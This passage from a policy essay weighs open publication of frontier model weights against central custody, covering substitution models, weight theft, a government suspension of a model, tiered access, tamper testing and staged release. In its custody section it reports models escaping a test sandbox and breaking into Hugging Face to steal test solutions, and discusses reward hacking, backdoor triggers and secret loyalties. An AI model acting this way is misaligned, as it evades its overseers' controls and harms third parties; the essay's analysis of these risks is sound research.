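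| Group | Average wait if the developer withholds | Chance of a substitute within a year | Added by publication (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 61% | 39 |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50 |
| Opportunistic adversaries | No substitute | 0% | 100 |

With these numbers, withholding holds back defenders more than the most dangerous attackers. Commey's main result is that withholding gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage in access over defenders exactly when the adversaries find substitutes faster. If defenders find them faster, the advantage goes to defenders. For example, if adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5, publication adds 82 percentage points to the adversaries' chance of access and only 22 to the defenders'.

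The result doesn't show that developers should publish, because opportunistic adversaries gain the most from publication. Commey also counts the harm these adversaries do, the general benefits of access, the extra protection that many independent defenders provide, and the disadvantage of being unable to recall a published model. With the baseline numbers, the best policy is to give selected defenders access for about 1.7 years and then publish with safeguards. Publishing immediately with safeguards is a close second, and permanent withholding is well behind. Commey warns against treating the 1.7 years as a recommendation, because it is close to the calculation's two-year maximum.

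Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs. Publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them and permanent withholding in 18.3%. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so they are not probabilities. Permanent withholding was best in 32.3% of cases with wider ranges and in 7.7% with narrower ones. Permanent withholding did best when opportunistic misuse was severe.

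None of the inputs comes from measurements. Nobody knows how long sophisticated attackers or ordinary defenders take to find a substitute, and the capability lag can't be used to work it out, because a model's release date is a poor guide to when a particular group can use it. Commey also says the most consequential structural assumption is the ordering of the policies' benefits, which in the baseline are larger for more open policies.

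The calculation also treats the two groups' waits as independent. This assumption fits secret routes, such as bought access, better than a release like K3, which gives everyone the file on the same day. If most substitutes arrive through public releases, attackers and defenders wait about equally long, and the attackers' advantage mostly disappears. The two sides would still differ in how quickly they can put the model to use, and a small hospital without 64 processors will be slow to do so.

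### What four months are worth

Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 January, and publishing its weights would help attackers break into 300 more organisations a year. The developer withholds them, but a rival publishes an equivalent model on 1 May. The four-month delay prevents about 100 break-ins. After that, attacks happen at the same rate as if the developer had published the weights, unless defenders have used the time to prepare.

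Commey gives a formula for the chance that a defender with early access has its protection in place before the adversaries find a substitute and before the model becomes public. If μ is the rate at which defenders finish this work, λ the adversaries' rate and τ the length of the head start in years, the chance is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

In the example, the head start τ lasts a third of a year and ends with the rival's release. If the adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 per year, a defender that needs about five months on average has roughly a 50% chance of finishing in time. A defender that needs two years on average has a 13% chance. Even an unlimited head start would raise that only to 34%, because the adversaries would usually find a substitute first.

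This assumes that defenders have access to the withheld model. If the developer doesn't share it, or if its safeguards block legitimate security work, as happened to Hugging Face, defenders start in May, at the same time as the attackers.

If hosted models stay four months ahead, defenders who can use them get a four-month start on every new capability, even though each one eventually spreads. The Decoder reports that AISI has warned that a shrinking lag leaves defenders less time to prepare.

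### Nonproliferation or adaptation

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for nonproliferation, in which governments would keep advanced chips and the weights of dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, much as they guard the materials for nuclear weapons. This policy can succeed even if some rival states build powerful models, as long as the few states able to do so all refuse to let them spread. Those states have a reason to refuse, because terrorists threaten them too. China's Commerce Ministry gave a similar reason for its draft controls, citing the risk that non-state actors could attack critical infrastructure.

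The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker once a model's weights are published. Uranium is still hard to obtain after someone else has built a bomb, but a single published copy of a model can supply everyone who has the hardware to run it. One government that allows publication can therefore undo the restraint of all the others.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argued in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that such restrictions fail over time. The first developer to reach a capability may spend heavily on it, but later ones can do it for less, until so many people can afford it that no one can control it. She therefore wants society to build up its defences before a capability spreads. Just Security similarly thinks export controls may gain time but cannot determine who leads in AI.

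Toner's argument assumes that costs will keep falling and that there will be enough time to build defences. If the most dangerous capabilities kept needing enormous numbers of chips, chip controls could delay them for many years. The evidence so far favours her view for general ability and hacking, where open-weight models have repeatedly caught up within months. For software, a few months can be enough time to prepare if maintainers get the model early and users install the fixes.

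A few months' delay would help much less against a pandemic weapon, because vaccines take much longer to develop than software repairs. Defence would require either a much longer delay, which American developers can't secure by themselves while others publish weights, or preparations that begin before any model has the capability, such as better detection of new viruses and stockpiles of protective equipment.

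## Whether a central custodian would be safer

Even if governments agreed to keep frontier weights out of circulation and kept to the agreement, somebody would still have to hold the weights. The fourth premise of the argument for central custody is that this custodian would preserve the model's values and would not be a comparable danger itself. But a custodian might mean well and still lose the weights to a thief, or it might guard them perfectly and use them to rig an election.

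### Who would hold the weights, and what they could do

The mildest form of central custody more or less exists already in the United States, where a few companies each keep the weights of their own best models. A government could go further by merging the leading developers into one national project or by taking them over. Several governments could also set up an international body to hold the weights for them all.

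| | Several companies | One national project | An international body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can retrain the model | Each company, for its own model | The project's leaders and the government above them | Whoever the member states put in charge |
| Who could stop abuse | Courts, regulators, rivals and staff | That country's courts and legislature, if they find out | The member states, if they agree |
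| What a thief can attack | Several targets, some weaker than others | One target, better guarded and more tempting | One target, with staff from many countries |
| Where users can go if the custodian turns bad | A rival company | A foreign model, if one exists | Probably nowhere |

An international body is the hardest custodian to picture in practice, though it may sound the fairest. The usual comparison is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites but doesn't hold any country's weapons. A body that held model weights would need data centres, and the country hosting them could seize them by force.

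Any of these custodians would keep powers that a developer loses by publishing a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists them as the ability to monitor, throttle, revoke, patch and retire. Anthropic has used several of them on Fable 5. The company keeps customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It also offers the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5, with strong safeguards, and to a small number of trusted security partners as Mythos 5, with fewer.

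In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic then trained a better classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often. Customers had no copies of the old version, so none of them could keep using it.

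These powers are an advantage over open release, but they protect only against misuse by customers. A bad custodian could use the same powers to monitor what its critics are working on and cut off their access.

### How hard it is to keep weights from thieves

A custodian whose weights are stolen also loses control of the model's values, because the thief can retrain the copy. The most detailed study of this risk is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by RAND, an American research organisation. It draws on interviews with more than 30 experts and describes 38 ways of stealing weights, in nine categories. Some are ordinary, such as guessing passwords or attacking outdated software. Others include bribing employees, planting a spy among job applicants, picking up signals that leak from equipment, and armed break-ins. Strong protection against one category doesn't make up for weakness in another,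 so a company with excellent software security can still lose its weights through a bribed employee.

RAND also defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Ordinary cloud security, more than a password to log in |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, security reviews by outsiders |
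| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | Access only through software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Stored weights cut off from outside networks, eight independent layers |

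In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve level 5. The experts mostly agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed deeply about the highest levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

The size of frontier models makes their weights harder to steal. The weights of A.X K2, for instance, fill about 1.4 terabytes. If hardware limited the data leaving the machines that hold them to one megabyte per second, a thief would need 16 days to copy the file, but the machines could still send well over 100,000 words of text every second. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful, while others considered them ineffective and harmful to legitimate users.

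Today's custodians seem to be around level 3. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported in December 2026 on security assessments that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below that level. The ratings came from two unnamed people, but they fit earlier estimates. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, thought most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at roughly level 3. According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, Brianna Rosen, a former official at the US National Security Council, told the *Financial Times* that this is well below what it takes to keep out a state like China.

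ynet also notes that the report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models. That is only mildly reassuring, because RAND found that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. Frontier weights have also leaked before. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time got out for good, and cites news reports about Meta's first Llama model and a model from Mistral.

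A stolen model does not always spread widely, though. A spy agency that steals one has good reasons to keep it to itself, since publishing it would help the agency's enemies and alert the victim. There would then be two holders instead of one. A criminal gang might sell copies, and an angry employee might post the file online. RAND's level 3 is meant to stop those people, so a custodian at that level may be fairly good at preventing public leaks but still lose its weights to a foreign government.

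Training techniques are harder to keep secret than weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that an important technique may exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and that an employee can give it away in a casual conversation. Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, training that costs $100 million would cost about $12.5 million two years later. A thief who gets the techniques early can avoid much of that wait and train a similar model without stealing the original weights.

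Distillation doesn't require the weights. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, CISA and FBI accused China-based AI companies of using distillation on American frontier models. RAND includes it in its list of 38 methods of attack.

Better security takes time and staff. Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and restricted the use of its development computers, according to ynet. Anthropic and Rosen both have reasons to stress the threat, but a company under commercial pressure would be unlikely to delay training by six weeks for show. The present custodians still have a lot of work to do if they are to keep weights from capable states. RAND expected that level 5 would probably need help from national security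 agencies, which would bring governments much closer to the weights.

### A custodian's own models can get out of hand

Protecting a model's weights from theft doesn't ensure that the model behaves safely. Hosted fine-tuning services can also weaken a model's safeguards, although the provider can still detect the altered version and shut it down. A different kind of failure occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests.

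ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* quotes OpenAI's account. The company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on hacking tasks in an isolated environment, where they could install software packages only through an internal service. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to gain full internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test, broke into its servers using stolen credentials and more unknown flaws, and obtained secret information that would help them cheat.

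To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had made altered copies that were less likely to refuse hacking requests. This was sensible, because a developer that never tests its models without safeguards won't know how dangerous they are. But it means that a custodian regularly has less restrained versions of its models on its own computers. These may be its newest and most capable models, and a thief who gets in might not have to remove the refusals.

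The incident is weak evidence about the models' values. The intrusion was a means to a higher test score rather than an attempt to hurt anyone, and OpenAI had deliberately weakened one of the models' safeguards. But OpenAI held the weights and ran the models in a supposedly sealed environment, and neither prevented the intrusion. OpenAI did not announce that its models were responsible until Hugging Face had warned the public about the breach.

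Custody did help after the attack, because OpenAI could investigate its own systems, name the models involved and tighten its controls. If somebody had carried out the attack with an altered open-weight model on rented servers, Hugging Face might never have found out who was behind it, and nobody could have taken the model away from whoever was running it.

The reward-hacking experiments suggest that a custodian's ordinary training can also produce broad misalignment by accident. Keeping the weights in custody therefore doesn't ensure that the model has good values, and a custodian has to work on both.

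### The custodian can retrain the model too

The most fundamental objection to the fourth premise is that the custodian could fine-tune the model too. It would already have the weights, along with the original training data, the staff who did the safety training and far more computing power than a hobbyist. If ten examples can remove most of a model's refusals, the custodian could do so within hours. The model would therefore keep its values only for as long as the custodian wanted it to. Central custody would reduce the number of people who might alter the model, most of whom have little power, but it would leave that ability with one very powerful custodian.

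The custodian also chooses the model's values. It may train the model to favour one side of a political dispute and sincerely believe that this is an improvement. An outsider who disagreed could not keep an older copy for comparison, because only the custodian would have one.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that control of frontier AI models could help a small group seize a country. People attempting this have always needed help from soldiers, officials and technicians, some of whom may refuse or reveal the plot. If AI systems can do much of this work and obey whoever runs the project, the plotters need far fewer people. Exclusive access to the best AI could also give the group an unmatched advantage in hacking or military planning.

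The same researchers worry about secret loyalties, where someone trains a model to serve them while it appears to serve everyone. Qi and colleagues made this easy to imagine by training a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to respond to secret words, although those words only removed its refusals. Loyalty to a person over months of varied work would be much harder to train, and nobody has shown that it would survive careful inspection. But a custodian would have more skill, more time and better tools than Qi and colleagues had.

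Concern about centralised AI predates current models. A 2024 Chatham House essay cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), saying that he expected the short- and medium-term effects of openness to be mostly good and recognised the risk that a few people might control the technology and monopolise its benefits. Bostrom was more hesitant than this suggests, since he also warned that openness about source code and science could tighten a race and leave developers less time for safety.

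Chatham House goes further than Bostrom and treats concentration of power as a basic AI risk that only decentralisation can reduce. It also argues that licensing would strengthen the companies that ask for it, because small developers find rules harder to meet. Its examples of the benefits of openness include BLOOM, a model built by more than 1,000 researchers that works in 46 languages, and a Māori organisation that uses open-source tools to preserve its language. These are good reasons to keep many models open, but they have little bearing on whether anyone should publish a model that could help start a pandemic, a question Chatham House hardly discusses. A company could also still dominate the market for hosting models whose weights are public.

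Security measures can make the problem of power worse. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing up information so that fewer people know everything. Both measures make theft harder, but they also leave fewer employees able to notice if the leadership trains a model to do something it shouldn't. An engineer who sees only one part of a project may not realise what the project is for.

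A single national project would be the most exposed to this. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) ask whether Western developers should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. A merger would end the race among Western companies but might intensify the race with China. It would leave fewer places to defend but might attract larger attacks sooner. They find these effects unclear. A merger would more predictably concentrate power, since the project would have no domestic rival, and this is their main reason for leaning against it.

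### How a government switched off Fable 5

The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how quickly a government can use a company's custody for its own purposes. Anthropic released the model on 9 June and three days later received an order against foreign access, which also covered its own foreign employees. In response, it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern.

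The order followed the report by Amazon's researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same task to other models and later reported that all of them could write the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report and called the government's reaction "way out of line" with it, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

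Most of this comes from Anthropic, which lost business because of the order and which also showed Moussouris the report. The government may have known things that it didn't share, but it never had to set out its evidence before the order took effect, so nobody outside could check whether the order was justified.

The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Customers got Fable 5 back the next day, after almost three weeks without it. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models. His department can reimpose them if circumstances change or the company breaks its promises. Some European lawmakers called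 this power a "kill switch" and argued that Europe needs its own AI.

A supporter of custody can fairly reply that this is how custody should work. If Fable 5 had been helping people attack power grids, the government could have stopped it within hours, and the same order would have been useless against a published model. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

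A custodian that can withdraw a dangerous model can also withdraw a useful one, or give it only to friends. In this case the harm was limited, since customers could use Anthropic's older models or go to another provider. If one custodian had held all the frontier models, a single letter could have cut off a foreign hospital or an opposition party and left it with no alternative. Nothing suggests that the US government had such a motive in June.

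### Can anyone check the custodian?

One reply to these worries is that a custodian can be constrained by outside oversight. Courts, legislatures and inspectors already oversee institutions that hold dangerous things. MAIAM would have independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, define who may use which systems, and have an international standards body coordinate them. According to ProtoThema, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, has supported giving independent evaluators access to companies' internal systems so that they can assess both the models and the safeguards.

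Inspectors would need access to the custodian's internal models, because it could offer a well-behaved model to everyone else and use a retrained one itself. They would need to know which versions exist, who uses them and what went into their training. They would also need a way to detect hidden loyalties, which nobody can yet do reliably, and the authority to stop the custodian if they found a problem, rather than only report it.

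Companies that might serve as a central custodian differ widely in outside safety grades. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic got the highest overall grade and led in five of six areas, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and its grades describe companies' practices rather than how much harm they cause. Still, any of these companies could be the custodian, and the case for trusting the best of them may not apply to the worst. The reviewers also flagged the industry's turn towards military uses, which makes governments major customers of the companies they are supposed to supervise.

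Another weakness of government supervision is that it protects the public from a rogue company but not from the government, which would be supervising itself in a national project. After the Fable 5 affair, Anthropic promised to give US agencies early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. That should help officials find dangerous abilities before a release, but it would also let a future administration with bad intentions see exactly what is available.

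Another reply is that several custodians could check one another. This worked to some extent in June. Amazon's researchers found the gap in Anthropic's safeguards, and Anthropic could defend itself by running the same task on models from OpenAI and Moonshot. If there had been only one frontier model, there would have been nothing to compare it with. Customers and unhappy employees can also leave for a rival, and a group that wanted to seize power would face other organisations with similar AI.

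But theft is more likely with several custodians than with one. If each custodian had an independent 5% chance per year of having its weights stolen (an invented figure), the chance of at least one theft in ten years would be about 40% with one custodian and 92% with five. A single project might attract more determined thieves, which would narrow the gap, but it might also be able to afford much better security, which would widen it. Competition also pushes each company to spend less time on security and testing.

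Companies in the same country may also be less independent than they look. Sobhan reports that in June 2026 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, even though chief executive Sam Altman said the process wasn't "optimal". Five companies that comply with their government would protect against abuse by that government little better than one would. Custodians in different countries would be a stronger check, but they would also be more likely to race each other, and citizens of one country can't do much about what another government does with its models.

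### Concentration as the lesser evil

The essay *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues that concentrated power, though dangerous, would be preferable in a future where advanced AI can design cheap weapons that nobody can defend against. Like Toner's argument, it starts from the falling cost of training. Deterrence can restrain a few nuclear states, but it breaks down as the number of actors grows, because sooner or later one of them is a terrorist or doesn't care about retaliation. Defence won't keep up either, since releasing two pandemics at once is much cheaper than preparing for several. On this view, the only remaining option is to stop most people from getting such weapons, which requires an authority stronger than everyone else.

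According to the essay, the United States and China will probably share this monopoly, but ordinary people might still live well. AI would make goods so cheap that supporting everyone would cost the rulers a tiny part of their wealth, and only a few rulers would need to care about the public. Those few could protect ordinary people by threatening to retaliate against any colleague who tried to get rid of them, much as North Korea's bombs deter an American attack.

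A commenter on the essay objects that many people enjoy dominating others as well as being kind to them, that absolute power makes both easy, and that the people who end up in charge may enjoy domination more than most. The commenter also disagrees with the essay about North Korea, arguing that it is one of the most oppressive states in the world because its government can threaten foreigners but its citizens can't threaten their government. According to the commenter, ordinary people gained political rights when firearms let a peasant kill a knight, so cheap weapons that favour attackers are a good thing.

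The first part of this objection is strong, because the essay's hopeful ending depends on a few rulers and their successors being unusually decent. The part about weapons is much weaker. A gun lets a peasant threaten a particular knight, but a pandemic kills the peasant's neighbours before it reaches the palace. The ability to kill millions of strangers gives ordinary people little say in government, and if a million people have it, the most reckless of them decides whether it is used.

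The case for concentration as the lesser evil is good if its premise is right, and much depends on how many technologies fit that premise. The evidence on defence supports it much better for biology than for software. A person could therefore accept central custody for models with dangerous biological abilities and still reject it for models that are only good at hacking or fraud. The essay's remedy is much broader, since it would put a permanent authority in charge of advanced AI in general.

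### What the premise requires

A rough calculation shows how the different risks fit together. Let r be the chance that wide release leads to a catastrophe over the next 20 years. Let k be the chance that the same sort of catastrophe happens under custody anyway, because of theft, an accident or somebody else's release. Let a be the chance that the custodian catastrophically abuses its power, and let H be how bad that would be compared with the catastrophe from release. If H is 2, for example, the abuse would be twice as bad. On these risks alone, custody is safer only if

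a × H < r − k.

Suppose that r is 10% and k is 4%. If both catastrophes would be equally bad, the chance of abuse has to be below 6% for custody to be safer. If a lasting dictatorship would be three times as bad, it has to be below 2%. If better security lowered k to 1%, these limits would rise to 9% and 3%, so the custodian could be somewhat less trustworthy. If leaks raised k to r, no custodian would be trustworthy enough to make custody safer. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The calculation also leaves out the benefits of open weights, which would make the condition harder to meet.

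Accepting the premise requires believing three things about the custodian. It must be able to keep the weights from anyone who would spread them. Today's companies may manage this against criminals, but probably not against the most capable states. It must also keep its own models under control while it trains and tests them. Finally, outsiders must be able to find out if it retrains a model for its own ends, and to stop it. Present arrangements don't provide this, although they could improve.

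The person must also believe that dispersed holders are more dangerous than this custodian. That can be true even if most of them are harmless, as long as a few would cause harm on a scale that defenders couldn't limit and the others couldn't use their copies to prevent it. Someone who expects AI to make pandemics easy to cause, and whose courts regularly overrule the government, has good reason to accept this premise. Someone who expects altered copies to be used mainly for fraud and hacking, and whose government jails journalists, has much less reason to accept it.

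These beliefs have to stay true for as long as the custody lasts. A company can get a new chief executive, or a country a new president, who then inherits control of the weights. In the Future of Life Institute's ranking, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh from one edition to the next, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Putting all frontier weights in one place is much harder to reverse than a ranking, because whoever controls the weights would have to give them up.

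## Arrangements between open release and central custody

A person could accept all four premises in part and still reject central custody. If altered copies are dangerous only in some fields, for example, that is a reason to restrict only models that are good in those fields. The argument also depends on the unstated premise that no milder arrangement would prevent most of the same harm with fewer drawbacks. Developers could instead restrict only the most dangerous models, test altered copies of a model before publishing it, give defenders a head start, leave dangerous knowledge out of the published weights, or keep publishing until something goes wrong.

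All of these arrangements, like central custody, fail if another developer ignores them and publishes an equally dangerous model. Foreign releases are therefore no reason to prefer custody. The main advantage of custody is that its mistakes are easier to correct, since nobody can recall published weights.

### Access by tier

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose that developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe. Most models would remain free to download. For a model that exceeds a risk threshold but has clear scientific value, only vetted researchers could download the weights, much as UK Biobank gives medical data only to approved users. Other people could experiment in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can use the model without getting its weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any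 open tier.

Advocates want common standards because companies now set different limits on which models they release openly. In 2025 Anthropic flagged its hosted model Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anyone could download DeepSeek's R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on combined tests of general ability. Those tests don't measure the same thing as Anthropic's undisclosed risk criteria, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but no shared standard existed for comparing the two models' risks.

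*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* sets out three tiers.

| Tier | Intended users | Weights | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Learning | Students, teachers, the public | Open | Anonymous use is acceptable |
| 2: Exploration | Researchers, developers, businesses | Open or restricted, depending on capability | Registration, identity checks and monitoring, stricter for more capable systems |
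| 3: Frontier | Vetted organisations | No public download | Full records of who uses the system and how; the operator can withdraw access |

An independent body would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the possible consequences in its field, and its purpose and safety record. The highest of the four ratings would determine its tier. A fairly weak model that can acquire resources and start other AI agents by itself would move towards tier 3. A developer couldn't get a powerful model into tier 1 by calling it educational.

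The proposal's principle is X ≤ B(C, A, D, S). X is the breadth of access, from 0 for none to 1 for anonymous downloads by anyone. The limit B falls as capability (C), autonomy (A) or the consequences in the system's field (D) increase, and rises with demonstrated safety (S). But the proposal gives no values for B, so no one can use the formula to decide an actual case.

One of its rules seems too strict. If testers can remove a system's safeguards, the rule would give the system the narrowest access its tier allows, or move it up a tier until its developer supplies better evidence. Using TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues found a way to make all 21 open-weight models they tested comply with harmful requests. Taken literally, the rule would restrict nearly all open-weight models, including the weak ones that the proposal wants students to have. It would make more sense to base access on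 what a system could do without its safeguards.

A tiered system addresses the second premise by limiting custody to models whose altered copies could do serious harm. But for those models, MAIAM's third tier is a form of central custody and has the same problem of who oversees the custodian. Its designers concede that the tier would concentrate capability in fewer hands.

Letting vetted institutions download the weights would spread control more widely, but any of them could leak the file. If 200 institutions each had a 1% chance of a leak per year, the chance of at least one leak within a year would be 87%. A public leak would in effect make the model open-weight. Sandboxes reduce this risk, but they leave researchers dependent on whoever runs the sandbox.

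### Testing altered copies before release

Before a model is released, testers can remove its safeguards, try to strengthen its dangerous abilities and measure what the altered copy can do. This approach assumes the first premise and checks whether the second holds for that model. OpenAI tested gpt-oss this way. In 2026 Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model for which anyone had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

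They also read the documentation for ten widely downloaded families of language models released between January and October 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety. Only gpt-oss came with tampering tests, and none of the ten reported tamper-resistant training or a staged release. Some developers may have done such work without reporting it.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a later and less clear case. Tse and colleagues, several of whom work for Z.ai, describe the early access the company gave to security partners but don't say whether anyone tested altered versions of the model.

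In the opinion piece *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI judged gpt-oss by its own framework and without external oversight. SecureBio helped with the biology tests, but OpenAI made the decision. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations. Mandatory tests by independent evaluators, close to what Amodei has asked for, would address both problems in any country that required them.

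Even if a model passed such a test, there would be considerable doubt about whether it could resist tampering. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers don't yet know which kinds of tampering a worst-case test should include, and trying every combination would take too much computing power. Testing also has to finish before the model is released, and attackers can then work on the weights for years, using methods that didn't exist when it was tested.

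Small error rates also add up. If each release had a 2% chance of passing by mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 releases would be about 33%. A custodian who discovered such a mistake could withdraw the model.

### Publishing after defenders have had access

In a staged release, the developer first gives a model to a small group, then offers it more widely as a hosted service, and finally publishes the weights. Z.ai followed this order with GLM-5.3. Developers who use this approach accept that the weights will eventually spread, and aim to make the second premise false by giving defenders time to prepare.

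The developer can also watch how people use the hosted model and cancel the release of the weights if there is more misuse than expected. This only helps if the developer is willing to cancel, and a company that has promised customers the weights by a certain date may be reluctant. A trial period with little misuse is also weak evidence of safety, because serious attackers have good reason to wait until they can run the model unobserved.

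Casper and colleagues describe technical options between hosting a model and publishing its weights. For example, a developer could put part of the model on the user's computer and keep the rest on a server. This slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part or train a replacement for it. Researchers don't yet know how hard that would be with a large model.

A developer could also lock a model to particular secure chips, but many users would not have them. Another possibility is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process encrypted data without decrypting it, but existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

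### Publishing without the dangerous knowledge

Filtering dangerous subjects out of the training data, or removing them with a method such as GRAM, also responds to the second premise, because altered copies would be less useful for the worst purposes. Casper and colleagues think filtering works better for whole scientific fields than for niche topics. It is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need much stricter filtering. Models may also be able to work out dangerous facts from harmless texts. As far as Casper and colleagues know, nobody has directly compared a large model that lacks knowledge of a field but has a search tool with a knowledgeable model on complex real tasks. If the search tool makes up most of the difference, filtering provides little protection.

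Filtering training data is more useful for biology than for computer security, where giving defenders a head start helps more. A developer could do both by leaving virology out of a model's training data and giving software maintainers access to the model several months before publishing the weights. This would protect against more of the serious harms than either measure alone, provided that filtering works on frontier models.

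### A framework that combines these measures

In November 2026 the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai published the framework by Tse and colleagues, which covers a model's whole life in six stages:

1. **Risk identification.** The developer lists the ways people could misuse the model and the accidents it could cause, including accidental damage to its safeguards.
2. **Risk thresholds.** The developer decides what level of risk would be unacceptable.
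3. **Risk analysis.** The developer tests the model, including altered versions, and compares it with what people can already get elsewhere.
4. **Risk evaluation.** The results put the model in a green, yellow or red zone.
5. **Risk mitigation.** The developer reduces the risk, mainly before release, for instance by filtering the training data.
6. **Risk governance.** The developer, hosting platforms and companies that adapt the model share responsibility for it.

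A model belongs in the green zone only if both it and its likely altered versions are acceptably safe. The developer can then publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, other people and organisations have to limit the damage.

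The thresholds depend on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what an altered copy could do and how well society could withstand the harm. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should reach a threshold at a lower capability level than a hosted one. That makes sense because its developer can't rely on monitoring or bans. They also say that a model that is acceptable in a resilient society could be unacceptable in a fragile one. People everywhere can download an open-weight model, so a developer who considered only the best-prepared countries would underestimate the danger to the rest.

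The framework also calls for lighter checks on models well below the closed-source frontier. As that frontier advances, a model that needed a third-party audit one year might qualify for a simplified evaluation two years later, even though an altered copy could do just as much harm. Tse and colleagues partly address this risk by telling developers to review the thresholds as capabilities accumulate.

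They leave out loss-of-control risks because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes these risks worse. The framework is also voluntary, and Z.ai has a commercial interest in rules that allow it to keep publishing weights. The framework is still stricter than the practice Casper and colleagues found in 2025.

### Waiting for a first serious harm

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander says he thinks open weights will probably have to end at some point, but he doesn't want to spend political effort on banning them now. He believes the public hates preparing for disasters and overreacts once they happen, so campaigners should demand early action only against dangers where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late.

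He puts an AI takeover in that category because a superintelligent AI would hide its intentions until it was sure to win. He thinks open weights add little to this danger, since hosted models are about six months ahead of open ones and, if aligned, could help people prepare. Epoch AI measured a lag of four months, which would leave less time to prepare.

Alexander argues that misuse by criminals is different. If they use open weights for hacking, the damage may run to billions of dollars, and governments will then act long before the internet collapses. He makes a similar argument about bioterrorism. Before AI makes attacks 1,000 times as effective, it will make them twice as effective, so someone mailing anthrax might kill two people instead of one. That would be enough to cause a panic and a ban. Open weights also let people own their AI instead of depending on a few companies, and he thinks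 supporters of open weights deserve a chance to show that defence can work.

The assumption that small harms come first is reasonable for hacking, because attacks happen every day and people are likely to notice if they get much worse. It is much weaker for bioterrorism. The strongest counterargument, which Alexander himself raises, is that bioterrorist attacks are so rare and AI progress so fast that nobody may try one between the twofold and the thousandfold improvement.

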